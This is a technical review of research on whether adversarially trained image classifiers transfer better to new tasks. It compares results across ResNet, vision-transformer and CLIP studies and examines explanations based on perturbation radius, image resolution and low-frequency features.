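In their main experiments, Utrera and colleagues retrain the last three blocks of a ResNet-50, which make up its whole last stage and hold more than half of its weights. The results therefore show how well the 13 frozen blocks serve as a base for new features, and how good a starting point the last three are. They provide little evidence about the original last-layer features, which retraining replaces.

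Comparing the two 2020 studies suggests that retraining mostly helps the standard network. The scores below are for ResNet-50 on the full CIFAR datasets, with the robust network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

| What is retrained | Study | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: standard | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | Salman and colleagues | 79.6 | 94.8 | 57.9 | 79.4 |
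| Classifier and three blocks | Utrera and colleagues | 95.4 | 95.9 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Whole network | Salman and colleagues | 97.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 87.3 |

From the first row to the second, the standard network gains about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. The robust network gains one point on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. Apparently its last-layer features already suited these tasks, while the standard network's features needed retraining, for which 50,000 images were enough. However, the studies used different training settings, and the first row includes Salman and colleagues' low baselines for the standard network.

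### Too large a radius

The network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, by contrast, loses its advantage on CIFAR-100 as the amount of target data grows. It leads the standard network by 2.9 points with 1,600 images and roughly matches it with 3,200 (51.34% against 51.46%). It then trails by 1.5 points with 6,400 images, 3.6 with 25,600 and 2.4 with the full dataset. It also falls below the standard network on CIFAR-10 from 12,800 images onward and on Fashion-MNIST from 25,600.

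With all the target data, the network trained at 4/255 still scores a point higher than the standard one on CIFAR-100. On the digit and character datasets, even the 8/255 network keeps a small lead with all the data, and on KMNIST it scores highest of the four networks.

However, the radius alone doesn't determine whether a network transfers well. Salman and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 at 8/255, and it beat their standard one by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 when the whole network was retrained. It also classifies ImageNet more accurately than the network Utrera and colleagues used (54.5% against 47.9%). The two networks have the same nominal radius, but the search for perturbations took 3 steps for one and 20 for the other. A shorter search tends to find weaker perturbations, so the networks may not be equally robust.

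### An earlier study found the opposite

A year before either of these studies, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* that robust source models gave lower clean accuracy than standard ones. They mainly studied whether robustness itself carries over to a new task. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, then retrained only the final classifier on CIFAR images. The standard network scored 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on CIFAR-100, and the robust one scored 88.3% and 68.9%.

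Utrera and colleagues reply that Shafahi and colleagues trained with a larger ε than the two robust models that transferred best, and that too large an ε hurts transfer to CIFAR. Shafahi and colleagues did use a larger ε, but only slightly larger than the 4/255 that worked well. Theirs was 5 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, or 5/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is much smaller than the 8/255 that didn't work well.

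The results of Salman and colleagues make the reply harder to accept. They also retrained only the final classifier, with ResNet-50s on both sides of the disputed radius:

| Source network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Shafahi and colleagues | 90.5 | 72.8 |
| Robust (5/255), Shafahi and colleagues | 88.3 | 68.9 |
| Standard, Salman and colleagues | 78.2 | 55.6 |
| Robust (4/255), Salman and colleagues | 93.4 | 77.2 |
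| Robust (8/255), Salman and colleagues | 93.7 | 76.7 |

If the radius explained the contradiction, a network trained at 5/255 should beat the standard one by about 15 points on CIFAR-10. The results differ more for the standard network, which scores 12 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 17 points higher on CIFAR-100 in the earlier study than in the larger 2020 study. The standard ResNet-50 of Kornblith and colleagues scored close to that of Shafahi and colleagues, so most of the contradiction comes from the larger study's weak fixed-feature baseline.

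The remaining difference is in the robust scores, which are 5 to 8 points lower in the earlier study. The less compute-intensive adversarial training or the different procedure for fitting the classifier may be partly responsible. Salman and colleagues mention that their finding is the opposite of the earlier one but don't explain why.

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier was too simple to use the robust features on CIFAR-100. Adding a hidden layer raised the classifier's training accuracy from 88.8% to 100% but did not improve its accuracy on new images. This suggests that a more flexible classifier wouldn't have helped the robust network.

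They also ran transfers that didn't involve ImageNet, and the robust networks did much worse than the standard ones. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the robust network scored 72.1% and the standard one 83.1%. Between two halves of CIFAR-100 with different classes, the scores were 58.5% and 71.4%. The radius was 8/255, and adversarial training had already cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 itself from 78.8% to 59.9%. An argument about the ImageNet radius doesn't apply to these results, which suggest that the advantage depends on a large and varied source dataset, or at least on a source task that the robust network can still do reasonably well.

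### Better features, or a bias that data can override?

The robust network may have better features for the task even if its lead disappears with enough target data, because retraining lets the standard network learn the features it lacks.

But adversarially trained models may transfer better only when target data is scarce. Engstrom and colleagues called robustness a prior, a preference for some features over others, and a prior is most useful when there is little evidence. A strong preference can also rule out information the task requires. The 8/255 network's results on CIFAR-100 fit this pattern. It is ahead when images are scarce, but falls behind once the standard network has enough examples to use information that the robust one seems to have discarded. With 13 blocks frozen, more target data can't restore all of that information. The network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 shows no comparable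 loss, so a milder preference seems to do little harm on these six targets.

The advantage of robust features on the same task can change sign with the number of training images, which would be odd if the features were simply more general. The results better fit the narrower claim that adversarial training on ImageNet gives a head start on some tasks. It is still unclear how much of that head start comes from the content of the features and how much from easier training.

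No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare robust and standard ImageNet networks on clean accuracy with only a few images per class. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes close in scale, with 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets, including Aircraft, Cars and Flowers. However, it uses adversarial losses for the retraining as well, so its results concern robustness on the target task.

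*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) varies the number of examples, but in a very different setting. Its models read some labelled examples and then classify a new one without any retraining. With 10 labelled examples, standard and adversarially trained models have nearly the same clean accuracy, 84.6% and 84.8%. With 500, the standard models reach 98.7% and the adversarially trained ones 94.1%. Because the experiment involves neither retraining nor an ImageNet network, it is weak evidence about the kind of transfer that Utrera and colleagues tested. Still, adversarial training lowers accuracy more as the number of examples grows, as it does for the 8/255 network on CIFAR-100.

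## Is the advantage mainly a matter of image resolution and coarse classes?

A ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 transfers far better than a standard one to CIFAR's tiny images, but worse to most ordinary photographs. With fixed features, it scores 15 points higher on CIFAR-10 but 8 points lower on Pets and 11 lower on Birdsnap. The headline comparison doesn't show these losses because Salman and colleagues chose the best ε separately for each dataset. In their appendix, the best robust network on nine of the ten datasets other than CIFAR is barely robust, trained at ε = 0.05 or less. The exception is Caltech-101, where the best robust network was trained at ε = 0.25.

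### The best radius for each dataset

The table shows fixed-feature accuracy (%) for ResNet-50, from the dataset that gains most at ε = 3 to the one that loses most.

| Dataset | Standard | Best radius | At the best radius | At ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 3 | 79.43 | 79.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 3 | 94.77 | 94.77 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 1 | 41.83 | 39.32 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 1 | 91.07 | 87.43 |
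| Cars | 44.52 | 0.5 | 47.28 | 40.34 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 0 | 91.28 | 86.49 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 0.01 | 54.82 | 49.30 |
| Food | 65.49 | 0.05 | 65.95 | 58.90 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 0.05 | 82.51 | 75.42 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 0.03 | 91.27 | 82.54 |
| Textures | 68.14 | 0.01 | 70.21 | 59.59 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 0.1 | 49.19 | 37.10 |

For the seven datasets from Flowers down, the exact best radius means little, because accuracy hardly changes between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. Flowers, for example, scores 91.28% at ε = 0 and 91.26% at ε = 0.1. The broad pattern is clearer, with accuracy highest at ε = 3 for the CIFAR datasets, at 0.5 to 1 for Aircraft, Caltech-101 and Cars, and at 0.1 or below for the rest.

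Retraining the whole network makes the losses smaller but doesn't remove them. In the test with six other architectures, the ε = 3 networks did worse in nearly every comparison outside CIFAR, with median losses of 4.4 points on Pets, 3.7 on Caltech-256, 2.5 on Flowers and 1.2 on Cars. The less accurate architectures lost the most. On Pets, DenseNet-161 lost 2.7 points and the small network MNASNet lost 17.8.

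Fine-grained classes, which differ in small details, don't fully explain where robust models do worse. Robust models do worse on Birdsnap and Pets, which are fine-grained, but they also lose 6.8 points at ε = 3 on Caltech-256, whose classes are ordinary kinds of object. They gain two points on Aircraft, where the task is to tell 100 models of aeroplane apart.

### The one-pixel example

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best radius depends on a dataset's granularity, meaning how far apart its classes are in the input. If a network must use small differences between images to tell the classes apart, a large radius should hurt transfer, because adversarial training makes the network insensitive to those differences.

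They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which a single pixel determines the class. The pixel is 0 in one class and 0.5 in the other, and every other pixel is 0 in both. A standard model can separate the classes perfectly, however small the difference. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is 0.5, so a model that gives the same output for every change of size up to ε = 1 must give both the same output.

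Now suppose that these images are 32 pixels wide and that the transfer program enlarges them to 224, the size ImageNet networks expect. Each pixel becomes a block of 7 by 7, or 49 copies, and the distance between the classes grows to

√(49 × 0.5²) = 7 × 0.5 = 3.5

The same model can now distinguish the two images. To give them different labels while keeping each label constant within a radius of 1, it needs the images to be more than 2 apart. Programs that blend neighbouring pixels instead of copying them, like the one Utrera and colleagues used, produce a smaller gap of about 2.4, which is still enough.

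If the colour values of two 224-by-224 photographs typically differ by 0.1, the images are about 39 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a perturbation of size 3 can't turn one into the other. The argument therefore has to be about the part of the image that identifies the class. For example, a pale bar on a bird's wing might cover 10 by 10 pixels and be 0.1 brighter than its surroundings in all three colour channels. The bar's ℓ2 size is only 1.7, so a perturbation within ε = 3 could erase it and leave the rest of the bird untouched. Training at that radius therefore discourages the network from relying on the bar.

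This explains why a large radius hurts on some datasets, but not why it helps on others. In the one-pixel example, the standard model is perfect at every resolution, so the robust model can at best match it. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust model leads by 15 points.

### Shrinking every dataset to the size of CIFAR

To test their hypothesis, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They kept the classes the same, so Pets still had 37 breeds. The CIFAR scores barely changed, as expected, because those images were already 32 by 32 pixels.

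On the other ten datasets, the effect of strong robustness reversed. The table shows the change in ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points, from the standard network to the ε = 3 network. The middle columns show the accuracies (%) used to calculate the fixed-feature change on shrunken images.

| Dataset | Full size, fixed features | Shrunk: standard | Shrunk: ε = 3 | Shrunk, fixed features | Shrunk, whole network retrained |
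|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | −1.5 | 56.55 | 78.86 | +22.3 | +3.7 |
| Caltech-256 | −6.8 | 42.73 | 59.79 | +17.1 | +1.9 |
| Pets | −8.4 | 53.98 | 69.43 | +15.5 | −0.5 |
| Aircraft | +2.1 | 15.87 | 28.59 | +12.7 | +2.3 |
| Flowers | −4.8 | 66.65 | 78.31 | +11.7 | −0.1 |
| Cars | −4.2 | 13.16 | 24.19 | +11.0 | +0.4 |
| SUN397 | −5.4 | 23.62 | 33.90 | +10.3 | +2.8 |
| Food | −6.6 | 36.46 | 46.45 | +10.0 | −0.1 |
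| Birdsnap | −11.3 | 13.85 | 22.98 | +9.1 | −0.6 |
| Textures | −8.6 | 41.28 | 43.83 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| Average | −5.5 | | | +12.2 | +1.3 |

With fixed features, shrinking the images takes the ε = 3 network from doing worse than the standard network on nine of these ten datasets to doing better on all ten. ResNet-18 also gains on all ten, and the best radius for ResNet-50 is now at least 1 on every dataset. Since the classes didn't change, resolution must determine which network does better here, and how fine the classes are matters much less. Dog and cat breeds are harder to tell apart in the shrunken images, yet the robust network leads on Pets by about as much as on CIFAR-10.

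Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for granularity and say that their evidence isn't conclusive. The test also doesn't fit their explanation well. Enlarging a small picture increases the distances between images, as in the one-pixel example, but shrinking a photograph and then enlarging it doesn't move the classes further apart than they were at full size. If the program averages each block of pixels and then copies the average back, the distance between two photographs can only stay the same or fall. This keeps the broad differences between images and removes the fine ones, so the test shows that strongly robust networks do relatively well when the fine detail is missing.

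Shrinking the images makes both networks worse, but the standard network loses more. On Food, the standard network drops 29 points and the robust one drops 12.5. On Pets, they drop 37 and 13. The standard network was trained on sharp photographs, and its last-layer features apparently work poorly on blurry ones.

The last column of the table supports this reading. When the whole network is retrained on the blurry images, the robust network's average lead shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.3, and it falls slightly behind on Birdsnap, Flowers, Food and Pets. Shrinking the images still helps the robust model relative to the standard one where the appendix allows a comparison. With full-size images and the whole network retrained, the ε = 3 ResNet-50 trails the standard one by 2.0 points on Aircraft, 1.7 on Birdsnap and 1.6 on Caltech-101. With shrunken images, it leads by 2.3 on Aircraft and 3.7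 on Caltech-101, and trails by 0.6 on Birdsnap. But most of the robust network's fixed-feature gain seems to come from features that already suit blurry images, and retraining a standard network largely removes that advantage.

Some of the gain may also come from the way Salman and colleagues fitted the final layer, which probably lowered their standard networks' scores on CIFAR. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on shrunken images with a more careful fit, so the 12-point average could be too high for the same reason.

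### Other ways of removing detail

Utrera and colleagues ran a similar test on two altered versions of Caltech-101, one with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and one with the highest frequencies removed, which takes out the finest detail. With the last three blocks retrained, the network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 beat the standard network by 4.6 points on both versions, scoring 83.7% against 79.1% on the low-resolution images and 85.3% against 80.7% on the filtered ones.

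They present these results as evidence that robust models are biased towards low resolutions and low frequencies. But the comparison lacks a control, because they don't report how the two networks do on unaltered Caltech-101. If the robust network also led by 4.6 points there, removing detail made no difference to the gap. The whole-network results of Salman and colleagues suggest that it did matter, since their ResNet-50 went from trailing to leading on this dataset when they shrank the images, but those networks had different training settings.

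A more direct test is to train a network to suit blurry images without making it robust. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* by altering the ImageNet training images, either shrinking each one and restoring it to its original size or blurring it. They then trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10 and measured the networks' accuracy on ImageNet under an attack with a radius of 0.25. For both ResNet-18 and a wider ResNet-50, training on the altered images improved transfer to CIFAR-10 relative to ImageNet accuracy but reduced robustness.

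"Relative to accuracy on ImageNet" is an important qualification. The main measure that Xu and colleagues use is relative transfer accuracy, which is target accuracy minus source accuracy, compared with the same difference for a standard model:

(target − source) − (target of standard model − source of standard model)

A network can score well on this measure by getting worse at ImageNet, even if it also gets worse at the target task. At ε = 3, the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues loses 8.4 points on Pets and 13.0 on ImageNet compared with the standard network, so its relative transfer accuracy on Pets is +4.6. Training on blurred images probably lowers accuracy on sharp ImageNet photographs too, which would raise the relative score even if CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed the same.

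Xu and colleagues also plot plain target accuracy in an appendix. They say that most of the training changes they tried improved it over the standard network, and that some beat the adversarially trained one. That remark covers all their methods, so it's weaker evidence about blurring in particular. Still, the experiment shows that training on blurred images can produce at least part of the pattern seen with robust networks (a better score on CIFAR-10 relative to ImageNet) while making a network less robust. It doesn't show that adversarial training works the same way, and because CIFAR-10 was the only target, it doesn't show how blurring affects transfer to sharp photographs.

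### Granularity or similarity to ImageNet?

Utrera and colleagues have a different explanation for why the best radius varies. They argue that targets similar to ImageNet need a smaller radius because strong adversarial training destroys low-level features learned from ImageNet that such targets could use. To support this, they compare networks trained at ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255. With 6,400 target images, moving to the larger radius lowers accuracy by 4.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, but raises it by 0.9 on SVHN (house numbers) and 1.2 on KMNIST (Japanese characters). On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy changes by less than half a point. The drop on CIFAR may be partly specific to their 8/255 network, since the one that Salman and colleagues trained shows hardly any drop.

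The two studies seem to contradict each other because they compare the CIFAR datasets with different things. Salman and colleagues report that CIFAR needs a larger radius than sharp photographs of birds, food and rooms, while Utrera and colleagues report that it needs a smaller one than digits, characters and clothing. Together, the results form a single order, with small radii for sharp photographs, larger ones for CIFAR and the largest for digits and characters.

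Both explanations predict that order. Digits resemble ImageNet least and sharp photographs resemble it most, with CIFAR pictures in between. Digits are also the coarsest of the three in Salman and colleagues' sense, since images of different digits, each a few thick strokes enlarged to 224 pixels, are very far apart in the ℓ2 norm. Neither group measured similarity or granularity directly. The experiment with shrunken images doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because blurring a photograph makes it both coarser and less like an ImageNet photograph.

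Some of the individual datasets do pull in different directions:

- Textures favours granularity. Its classes, such as "striped" or "bubbly", are unlike the object classes of ImageNet, so similarity would predict a large radius. Instead the best radius for ResNet-50 is 0.01, and accuracy falls by 8.6 points at ε = 3.
- The four fine-grained datasets of birds, pets, cars and aircraft favour similarity. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and dozens of birds among its classes, but very few kinds of aeroplane. At ε = 3, ResNet-50 loses 11.3 points on Birdsnap and 8.4 on Pets, but only 4.2 on Cars, and it gains 2.1 on Aircraft. A standard ImageNet network has presumably learned detailed features for dogs and birds, so it has more to lose there.

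The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that a large radius does harm when the target task depends on fine detail and standard training on ImageNet would have taught the network to use that detail. Aircraft may meet only the first condition. This is an inference from a few datasets, and a proper test would need target datasets that differ in only one of the two conditions. Utrera and colleagues come close to the granularity account when they suggest, as a topic for future work, that robust models may transfer slightly worse when the target dataset's labels are closely related.

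### How much do low frequencies explain?

Any image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark that repeat at different rates. Slow repetitions, or low spatial frequencies, carry broad shapes and shading, and fast ones carry edges and fine texture. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so it can hold at most 16 cycles of light and dark across its width, while an image 224 pixels wide can hold 112. Enlarging a CIFAR image adds pixels but no detail, so a network that depends on patterns finer than 16 cycles per image width gets almost no useful information from it.

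Adversarial training could easily push a network towards relying on lower frequencies. Most of the contrast in photographs is in broad patterns, and fine patterns are faint. A perturbation of limited ℓ2 norm can therefore cancel fine detail much more easily than broad shapes, just as it could erase the wing bar but not the bird. On this view, the one-pixel example and the preference for low frequencies reflect the same effect.

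Researchers can check which frequencies a network depends on from the perturbations that fool it. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, then filtered the attacked images to keep only the low frequencies and gradually added the higher ones. With only the low frequencies, standard convolutional networks did about equally well on attacked and unattacked images. As higher frequencies were added, their accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the harmful part of the perturbation was in the middle and high frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, the low and middle frequencies of the perturbation already did damage, and accuracy didn't collapse when the rest were added.

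That matches the expected shift, but we can't assume the same holds for ImageNet networks. The highest frequency in a 32-pixel image is 16 cycles per image, which is low for a 224-pixel image. If a network avoids fine detail on CIFAR, the detail it avoids is still present when CIFAR images are enlarged.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares one standard and one adversarially trained vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) on ImageNet itself. The perturbations that fooled the standard network were more concentrated in the middle frequencies and contained less high-frequency detail than those for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one pair of networks, of a different type from the ResNets in the transfer experiments, and nobody tested how well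 they transfer.

Relying on low frequencies is also different from being robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them more robust without adversarial training. The more robust of these networks relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.87) and on a middle band from 28 to 56 cycles (0.98). To test whether this reliance caused the robustness, the researchers trained other networks on images with everything outside a chosen frequency band scrambled.

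Networks pushed towards low frequencies became only slightly more robust, if at all, even though their preferences shifted much more than those of the brain-guided networks. Pushing networks towards the middle band made them less robust. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency preference is mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust. They didn't study adversarially trained networks or transfer, so their result is only indirect evidence here. But together with Xu and colleagues' blurring experiment, it suggests that robustness and a preference for low frequencies don't always occur together, and that the preference may be what helps on CIFAR.

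On present evidence, low resolution accounts for most of the largest fixed-feature gains. Those gains are on CIFAR, and shrinking other datasets to the same size produces similar gains on nearly all of them. The six main target datasets in Utrera and colleagues' study also contain small images, so the study mostly covers conditions that favour robust networks. For these targets, it is more accurate to call the robust features "better suited to blurry images" than "more general", since they do worse on most sharp photographs.

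Resolution doesn't explain the whole advantage. With few training images, Utrera and colleagues' robust network beats the standard one by much more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 32-pixel images. An earlier study found that a robust ImageNet network did slightly worse than a standard one on CIFAR-10, so low resolution doesn't guarantee an advantage. Adversarial training with a moderate perturbation radius also improves ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy on full-size images from Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101. These gains are much smaller than the ones on CIFAR, but low-resolution target images can't explain them.

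A useful experiment would train a standard network on blurred ImageNet photographs and compare its accuracy with a robust network's on all twelve datasets at full size. If the standard network matched the robust one on CIFAR and also gained on Aircraft and Cars, a preference for low frequencies would explain nearly the whole advantage. If it matched only on CIFAR, the robust network's smaller gains on datasets such as Aircraft and Cars would need another explanation. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

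## Does the advantage hold for newer models and other kinds of data?

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2020 fixed-feature test on a newer kind of network. It found that a robust vision transformer did worse than a standard one on clean images for all seven targets tested.

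Most studies since 2020 have tested whether a model's robustness carries over to a new task, rather than whether adversarial training improves clean accuracy on that task. The answers can differ. This section covers clean accuracy first because the robust-features explanation depends on it.

### Transformers pretrained without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images. Kowalczuk and colleagues used a self-supervised method called DINO, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. They took a DINO transformer trained on ImageNet and made a robust copy with a technique called DeACL. DeACL trains the copy so that its features for a clean image are close to the original network's, and its features for a perturbed image are close to its own features for the clean one. They then froze both networks and trained a linear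 layer on each one for every target.

| Target | Measure | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 94 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | 76 | 72 |
| STL-10 (10 classes, small photographs) | Accuracy (%) | 98 | 97 |
| ADE20k (labelling each pixel of a scene) | Overlap (%) | 27 | 24 |
| Cityscapes (the same for streets) | Overlap (%) | 45 | 36 |
| PASCAL VOC (the same for objects) | Overlap (%) | 56 | 51 |
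| NYU Depth (distance of each pixel) | Error, lower is better | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Robust ResNets gained most on CIFAR, but the CIFAR rows here left much less room for robustness to help, because the standard network already scores 94% on CIFAR-10. That is about the same as the robust ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues and 14 points more than their standard one.

The result still doesn't clearly refute the transfer advantage. DeACL rewards the copy for imitating the standard network, so training does little to encourage new, more general features. Kowalczuk and colleagues also used one learning rate for every encoder and report single scores rounded to two decimals, so the gap on STL-10 could be close to zero. The experiment does show that making a good network robust afterwards needn't improve its features for other tasks, even those with small images.

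Earlier researchers had combined self-supervision with adversarial training from the start. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) lists three of their models, which score 79%, 80% and 87% on clean CIFAR-10 images. It doesn't include matching models trained without adversarial examples, so these scores can't show whether adversarial training helped.

### Image-text models made robust afterwards

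OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and their captions and released it in 2021. It turns images and texts into vectors and places matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, a program compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a beagle" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no training images from the target task.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested two ways of making CLIP's image encoder robust. Both run adversarial training for two passes through ImageNet. The older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed images to the names of their ImageNet classes. Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, ignores the labels. It keeps the features φ of a perturbed image z close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image x, by minimising

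max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖²

The table gives clean zero-shot accuracy (%) at two ℓ∞ radii.

| Dataset | CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 50.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
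| Aircraft | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| Pets | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Textures | 55.2 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 38.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Average of all 13 datasets | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |

Both TeCoA models lose accuracy on all thirteen datasets. FARE loses accuracy on eleven at the smaller radius and on twelve at the larger one. Its only notable gain is about 1.5 points on Caltech-101, which is also one of the few full-size datasets where all four ResNet architectures gained.

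The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from robustness. TeCoA at 2/255 raises accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, so the encoder has specialised in ImageNet's classes. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet might reduce performance on other datasets similarly, but the comparison includes no encoder fine-tuned that way. FARE doesn't use the labels, but like DeACL it is trained to copy the original features, so it is unlikely to improve on them.

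Measuring zero-shot accuracy also puts the robust encoders at a disadvantage that they didn't have in fixed-feature transfer. In the 2020 experiments, a new linear classifier could adapt to whatever features the robust network had. Here CLIP's unchanged text encoder supplies the classifier, and it was trained to match the original image encoder's features. A robust encoder might keep all the information about flowers and still score badly because its image vectors no longer align with the text vectors for the flower names. Training a linear classifier on each encoder's features would distinguish this misalignment from a loss of information, and would take little compute.

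The same caution applies when the encoder feeds a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest of the system. LLaVA's average clean score on four captioning and question-answering sets fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE at 2/255, and to 55.2 with TeCoA at 4/255.

### An image-text model that was robust from the start

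In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) moved past the limits of ImageNet by adversarially training an image encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on about a billion web images. This involved far more adversarial pretraining than any ImageNet model gets. The first stage used 5.12 billion training samples at low resolution and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Two shorter stages raised the resolution, and the last one also raised the radius to 8/255.

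The next table compares its clean zero-shot accuracy (%) with that of two standard models: OpenAI's CLIP at the same image size, and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on a different set of 400 million images.

| Dataset | ΔCLIP (robust) | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 77.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| Cars | 91.7 | 79.4 | 89.6 |
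| Aircraft | 40.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Flowers | 77.0 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| Pets | 92.1 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
| Textures | 60.0 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| EuroSAT | 37.8 | 61.4 | 62.3 |

ΔCLIP beats OpenAI's model on six of the nine datasets and OpenCLIP on seven. This seems to support the 2020 claim at a much larger scale, and it shows that a strongly robust model can have good clean accuracy on new tasks.

This comparison doesn't show that robustness caused the gains. ΔCLIP is also a larger network, it was trained on different images, and half of its captions were synthetic. The last two columns show how much such differences matter. OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP are both standard models of nearly the same design, yet they differ by ten points on Cars, almost as much as ΔCLIP's lead over OpenAI's model there. A standard model of ΔCLIP's size, trained on the same data, would show whether robustness caused the gains.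 Wang and colleagues don't report one, presumably because their largest model already took about a week to train on a very large computing cluster.

In their own tests with LLaVA, the choice of baseline affects the result. LLaVA does better with ΔCLIP than with OpenAI's lower-resolution encoder on three of four captioning and question-answering sets. On a second group of seven benchmarks, where OpenAI's encoder also gets 336-pixel images, the ΔCLIP version scores lower on all of them, mostly by a little (61.8 against 62.0 on one set of questions, 52.2 against 54.1 on another).

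### Satellite and medical images

Every robust image-text model does badly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of ten kinds of land cover, such as pasture, forest and motorway. The standard models get over 60% right, while FARE and TeCoA get between 18% and 26%. Their fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has no such pictures, doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because ΔCLIP learned from a varied web collection and still trails by more than 23 points.

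This is hard to explain by resolution alone, because EuroSAT images are only 64 pixels wide and the robust ResNets had the advantage on small images. One possible reason is that types of land cover differ in faint colour and texture, which a perturbation within the radius can erase. Another is again the text encoder, since few captions on the web describe land cover from above. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

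There is less evidence from medical images. Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP on PCAM, where the task is to say whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The original model scores 52.0% and the robust versions about 50%, which is also what guessing gives. Because the original does little better than guessing, these scores can't show whether robust training reduces accuracy on medical images.

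*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) reports a better result on aerial and tissue images, but for networks trained to handle heavy blur or missing parts of the image. These networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes and, after fine-tuning, beat the competing methods on all five target datasets. This supports the idea that training for degraded images can help on distant domains, but it doesn't test adversarial training, because the blur and masks are fixed or random.

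### Newer classifiers, and text

Newer classifiers lose less accuracy on ImageNet when trained to be robust. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compares several networks at an ℓ2 radius of 3, the value used in many of the ResNet experiments. Clean accuracy is 70.8% for XCiT-S12, a small transformer, and 70.6% for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, about eight points higher than for the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues. If higher source accuracy helps among equally robust models, as Salman and colleagues suggest, these networks should transfer better than the robust ResNets did.

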